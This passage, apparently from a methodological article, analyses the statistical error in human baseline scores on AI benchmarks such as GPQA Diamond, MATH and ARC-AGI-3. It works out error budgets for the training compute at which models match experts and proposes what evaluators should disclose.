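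With 20 problems each, smaller gaps are hard to detect. The ambivalent student scored 65% and the medallist 90%, which gives a z of 1.98, just enough to reject a gap of zero at the 5% level. But the interval built from the two Wilson intervals extends down to a gap of −1 point, so it includes zero. The data therefore can't establish that the compute distance between these two people is above zero, even though hardly anyone would doubt that the medallist is the better mathematician.

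Other widths are harder to reject than a width of zero, because error in the slope now affects the test. One such width comes from the Policy Lab's scale, where the medallist is a top performer, 2.99 units above the skilled generalists. At 0.39 units per OOM, that gives a width of 7.7 OOMs. The next table shows the size of z for several stated widths, assuming a 20% error in the slope of the line or the steepness of the logistic.

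| Stated width | z on straight line | z on logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 OOM | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 OOMs | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 OOMs | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 OOMs | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 7.7 OOMs | 2.8 | 1.94 |

The MATH scores are compatible with a compute difference of 2 OOMs (a hundredfold) and with one of 5 OOMs (a hundred-thousandfold). A straight-line fit rejects a difference of 7.7 OOMs, but a logistic fit narrowly fails to reject it. The test also ignores any uncertainty in the 7.7 figure, even though the Policy Lab lists only two scores for top performers, one of which is the same medallist's 90% on MATH.

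## A complete error budget, and what would shrink it

For example, estimating the training compute at which models match experts on GPQA Diamond requires six inputs, most of which involve an assumption.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 75.5% | Midpoint of the published scores, 69.7% and 81.2% |
| Sampling error | 3.3 points | Assumes one independent answer per question |
| Disagreement between the published scores | 3.3 points | Assumes every value between them is equally likely |
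| Local slope | 10.6 points per OOM | Assumes a logistic with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepest slope of 12 |
| Error in the curve's height | 2 points | Assumed |
| Scatter of models around the curve | 5 points | Assumed |

The third row uses the standard deviation of a uniform distribution, which is its width divided by √12, so a width of 11.5 points gives 3.3 points. The two human errors combine to √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points. The assumed scatter is slightly low, since the eight models from Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B scatter by about 7 points around their fitted line. Errors in the compute figures have no separate row because the scatter already includes them.

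The logistic curve through Llama 3.1-405B's result reaches 75.5% at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute with mid-2024 methods. The next table adds up the variances, in squared percentage points, for the average curve and for one new model.

| | Average curve | One new model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of experts | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Disagreement between scores | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Height of the curve | 4.0 | 4.0 |
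| Scatter | – | 25.0 |
| Total variance | 25.8 | 50.8 |
| Standard error | 5.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Standard error of the crossing | 0.48 OOM | 0.67 OOM |
| 95% interval | ± 0.9 OOM | ± 1.3 OOMs |
| Human share of the variance | 84% | 43% |

The average curve therefore reaches the expert score between 5.8 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and most of that uncertainty comes from the human data. For a developer planning one training run, the range widens to between 2.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because the developer's own model may fall above or below the curve. That possible deviation accounts for half the variance in the wider range, and no human study can reduce it.

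These ranges come from approximating the curve as a straight line near the crossing. Inverting the logistic at both ends of the score range instead gives asymmetric intervals, which extend 0.9 OOM below the estimate and 1.1 above it for the average curve, and 1.2 below and 1.7 above for the single model.

The human shares depend on the 2-point error assumed for the curve, but not on the slope, which divides every error equally. If the curve's error is 5 points instead, the standard error for the average curve rises to 0.65 OOM and the human share falls to 47%. An error that large is plausible, because the crossing is two OOMs beyond Llama 3.1-405B, the highest-scoring model with known training compute in Epoch AI's table.

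Few benchmark papers publish a budget like this. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) does, for a comparison of models with five people on 37 reasoning questions. The small samples of questions and people contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and variation between a model's runs contributes less. The best estimate for GPT-5 is the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% lower confidence bound, with all three errors included, is the 86th percentile.

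### One interval or two crossings

The most debatable entry in the budget is the 3.3 points for the disagreement between the two expert scores. The argument for including it is that both scores are meant to measure how well specialists do on the same 198 questions, and nobody can be sure which is more accurate. Someone setting a compute threshold needs a single range, which would be too narrow if it left out the disagreement.

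However, no group of experts scored 75.5%. The two scores don't differ only by chance, so testing more people under either procedure wouldn't bring them together. The size of the entry is also arbitrary. If exactly one of the scores is right, and each is equally likely to be, the standard deviation is 5.75 points instead of 3.3. That raises the standard error of the average crossing to 0.65 OOM and the human share to 92%.

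The alternative is to calculate a crossing for each score, with the same 3.3 points of sampling error and 2 points of curve error.

| Expert score | Crossing (FLOP) | 95% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 69.7% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ to 6.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 81.2% | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 75.5%, combined | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁸ |

Human scores can be combined into a single interval when the disagreement is about a fact, such as how a newly recruited expert would score. That interval should give more weight to 69.7% than to 81.2%, because the selection of questions probably inflated the higher score. If the disagreement is about a definition, such as whether a doctoral student counts as an expert, each definition needs its own estimate of the compute at which models match humans.

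The GPQA Diamond scores may differ for both reasons. Publishing two crossings is safer than publishing one combined interval, because readers can combine the crossings with whatever weights they like but can't recover them from the interval.

### What each remedy would gain

The table shows how the standard error of the crossing, in OOMs, would change if researchers improved only one part of the calculation.

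| Change | Average curve | One new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Four times as many experts | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| One agreed expert score | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| One agreed score and four times as many experts | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Four times as many models | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Same questions, equally hard for people and models | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| A benchmark twice as steep, with the same errors in points | 0.24 | 0.34 |

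**More participants.** Quadrupling the number of experts halves the sampling error. But while the disagreement remains, even an unlimited number would only reduce the average crossing's standard error to 0.36 OOM. A new study that defines its experts in advance would address both the sampling error and the disagreement.

The gain is larger where the existing baseline comes from very few people. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models with one volunteer, who answered 200 questions in a single session at one minute each. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, one person's score has a standard error of at least 10 points as an estimate of the group average. At 10.6 points per OOM, a 10-point error alone would be 0.94 OOM, twice the total error for the average GPQA Diamond crossing.

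**Adding more models near the crossing** would hardly help if the curve error is only 2 points. If it is 5 points, reducing it to 2 would cut the standard error of the compute estimate from 0.65 to 0.48 OOM, as much as some of the improvements to the human data would.

Models that score between 60% and 85% already exist. Epoch AI's table includes OpenAI's o1-mini at 61% and o1-preview at 70%, which is almost exactly the lower expert score, but it gives no training compute for either. By 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page was 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra, far above both expert scores. So compute figures for models in the 60% to 85% range would help more than new models would. Reasoning models such as o1-preview would need their own curve, though, or a separate account of their reinforcement learning compute.

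**A steeper benchmark.** Doubling the slope halves every error in the budget if the errors in points stay the same. They may not, since Denain's steeper trend on MATH Level 5 is also much noisier. Suppose a benchmark has the same slope as MATH Level 5, 17 points per OOM, but twice the scatter and twice the curve error assumed here. The standard error for the average curve would fall to 0.36 OOM, but for one new model it would rise slightly, to 0.69 OOM.

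The important quantity is the slope relative to the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) provides evidence for a related measure from 465 models on 30 benchmarks. It defines signal as the spread of scores across models, and noise as the variation in a model's score during training. Scaling-law predictions of scores had larger errors on noisier benchmarks. A pilot with a few models could therefore help choose a benchmark before anyone pays for a large human study.

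The budget already assumes that experts and models answered the same 198 questions, and that a question's difficulty for experts correlates at 0.5 with its difficulty for models. If they had answered different questions, the standard error for the average curve would be 0.51 OOM. If they had answered the same questions and found them equally hard, it would be 0.45 OOM.

The analysis gets even this small gain only if it keeps human and model scores paired on the same items. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how readers revise beliefs about story characters, compares three human evaluations with 18 models. It repeatedly resamples the source stories, using the same sample for people and models each time. The paper cautions that this doesn't estimate how scores vary across a wider human population.

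Humans and models also have to take the test in the same format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test with two versions. One asks for a single correct answer, and the harder one asks for every correct answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the first and 44% on the second. The published expert score comes from the harder version, but developers often reported models' scores on the easier one. On a curve that rises 10.6 points per OOM, a 15-point mismatch would shift the crossing by 1.4 OOMs, about three times the standard error in the budget.

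### A larger baseline: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an unusually large human study. At a test center in San Francisco, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. They received $115–140 per session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. The researchers excluded people who made little effort.

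With about six weakly correlated attempts per person, the study's overall success rate would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. An equally precise expert study on GPQA Diamond would reduce the standard error of the average crossing from 0.48 to 0.38 OOM, or to 0.21 OOM if everyone also agreed on which experts to use.

Despite the large total, only about ten people tried a typical environment. In the data accompanying the ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, five of ten people solved environment ar25. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 24% to 76%. Across the 25 public environments, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. Weighting each environment equally raises the average to 45%, because one environment with 54 attempts had a low success rate.

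Selection also biases these rates upwards, much as it does on GPQA Diamond, because the designers kept an environment only if at least two people solved it. If ten people tried an environment that just 15% of the public could solve, there would be a 46% chance that two or more of them solved it, and its recorded success rate would then be at least 20%. Testing a fresh group of players on the environments that were kept would avoid this bias.

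The benchmark's official score measures efficiency rather than the share of environments solved. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, up to a cap. If the human count is 10% too high, the model's score is 21% too high. An error in the human baseline therefore shifts the models' curve rather than the horizontal human line, which still changes the compute at which the two cross.

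The foundation originally used the second-best player on each level as the human baseline, then switched to the median player because one lucky run could make the baseline too strict. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, a model that needs 30 scores 11% against the first baseline and 25% against the second. The median includes only players who completed the level, so it describes successful players rather than the average person.

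### Does a published forecast include baseline error?

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* forecast that AI models would match top human performers around October 2027. Its 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028. The forecast extends a straight line through the capability scores of the leading models until it reaches 4.53, the top performers' score. This gives a date rather than an amount of training compute, but an error in the human score affects both estimates in the same way.

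The interval leaves out that error. The Policy Lab describes the interval as "not accounting for uncertainty on the top performer performance threshold". The 4.53 comes from only two scores, the Olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH and a top player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken.

Epoch AI excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores from its capability index to avoid highly uncertain estimates. Of the five human groups in the Policy Lab's main results, only the skilled generalists have enough scores to meet that requirement.

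The forecast line rises about 0.82 units a year between the domain experts' score of 2.54, which models reached in May 2025, and the top performers' 4.53. At that rate, the published interval of five months either way corresponds to only 0.34 units, so a missing error of that size would shift the forecast date by as much as the interval allows.

The medallist's MATH score has a 95% interval of 70% to 97%. On a logistic curve with a steepest slope of 17 points per OOM, and at 0.39 capability units per OOM, that is about 0.75 units either way, or 11 months. If the GeoBench score is equally uncertain and the two errors are independent, averaging the two scores' estimates reduces this to about 8 months. Combining that with the published uncertainty of 5 months either way gives about 9 months either way, so the interval would run from January 2027 to July 2028, nearly twice as wide as the published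 one.

This calculation is rough, and it leaves out differences between top performers because each score comes from one person. The definition of a top performer is also uncertain. The Policy Lab's examples include both the top 5% of test-takers and the best result. Under a normal distribution, the top 5% starts 1.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of a million people is nearly 5 above it.

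The Policy Lab does calculate a separate margin for each human group. It shifts the group's capability score until the fitting error rises by 5%, and calls the range a 95% interval. In ordinary least squares, a 5% rise gives a 95% interval only when there are about 80 more data points than fitted parameters. Adding this margin to the forecast would be better than omitting it, but the margin's true coverage is unknown.

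### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can check for errors like these only if the people who run human studies publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Most of its criteria for human baselines would suit any benchmark. Each criterion has a minimum and a higher level for full credit.

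| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details supporting the reason, and the limits of the comparison |

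The developer must put this information in its own report, even if someone else ran the human study.

A report can meet the minimum without giving any uncertainty for the human score, and readers then can't put an interval on a crossing. A fully reported baseline can still be imprecise. In the standard's invented example of a complete entry, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The standard error is about 5 points, or half an OOM of training compute at the slope used here for GPQA Diamond.

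Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, before the standard was published. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

*HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on language tasks, gives a 95% interval for every human score. On an emotion classification task, people scored 45.8%, with an interval from 32.6% to 59.7%, while the best model scored 75.4%. The limits match the Wilson formula for 22 right answers out of 48, so the interval covers chance variation in the answers but not differences between people. Readers therefore also need to know what an interval includes.

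Anyone reporting a crossing compute has to disclose details about the model curve as well as the people tested. The template below adds items about the curve to those in STREAM, and is filled in for the lower GPQA Diamond score.

| Item to report | Example: expert score of 69.7% |
|---|---|
| Who took the test, and how many | Experts with doctorates, probably recruited by OpenAI; number unpublished |
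| Time, tools and incentives | Missing from OpenAI's announcement |
| Did their answers help select the questions? | Probably not |
| Score, standard error and spread between people | 69.7%; 3.3 points, assuming one answer per question; spread unpublished |
| Questions and format for people and models | 198 four-option questions for both |
| Models, curve and ceiling | Logistic through Llama 3.1-405B, from 25% to 100% |
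| Slope and curve error at the crossing | 11.6 points per OOM; 2 points, assumed |
| Type of compute and date of methods | Pretraining, mid-2024 |
| Average curve, one new model or frontier | Average curve |
| Crossing and 95% interval | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (3.3 × 10²⁶ to 6.8 × 10²⁷) |
| Errors in the interval | Sampling of answers and height of the curve |
| Errors left out | Differences between experts, choice of expert score, and shape of the curve |
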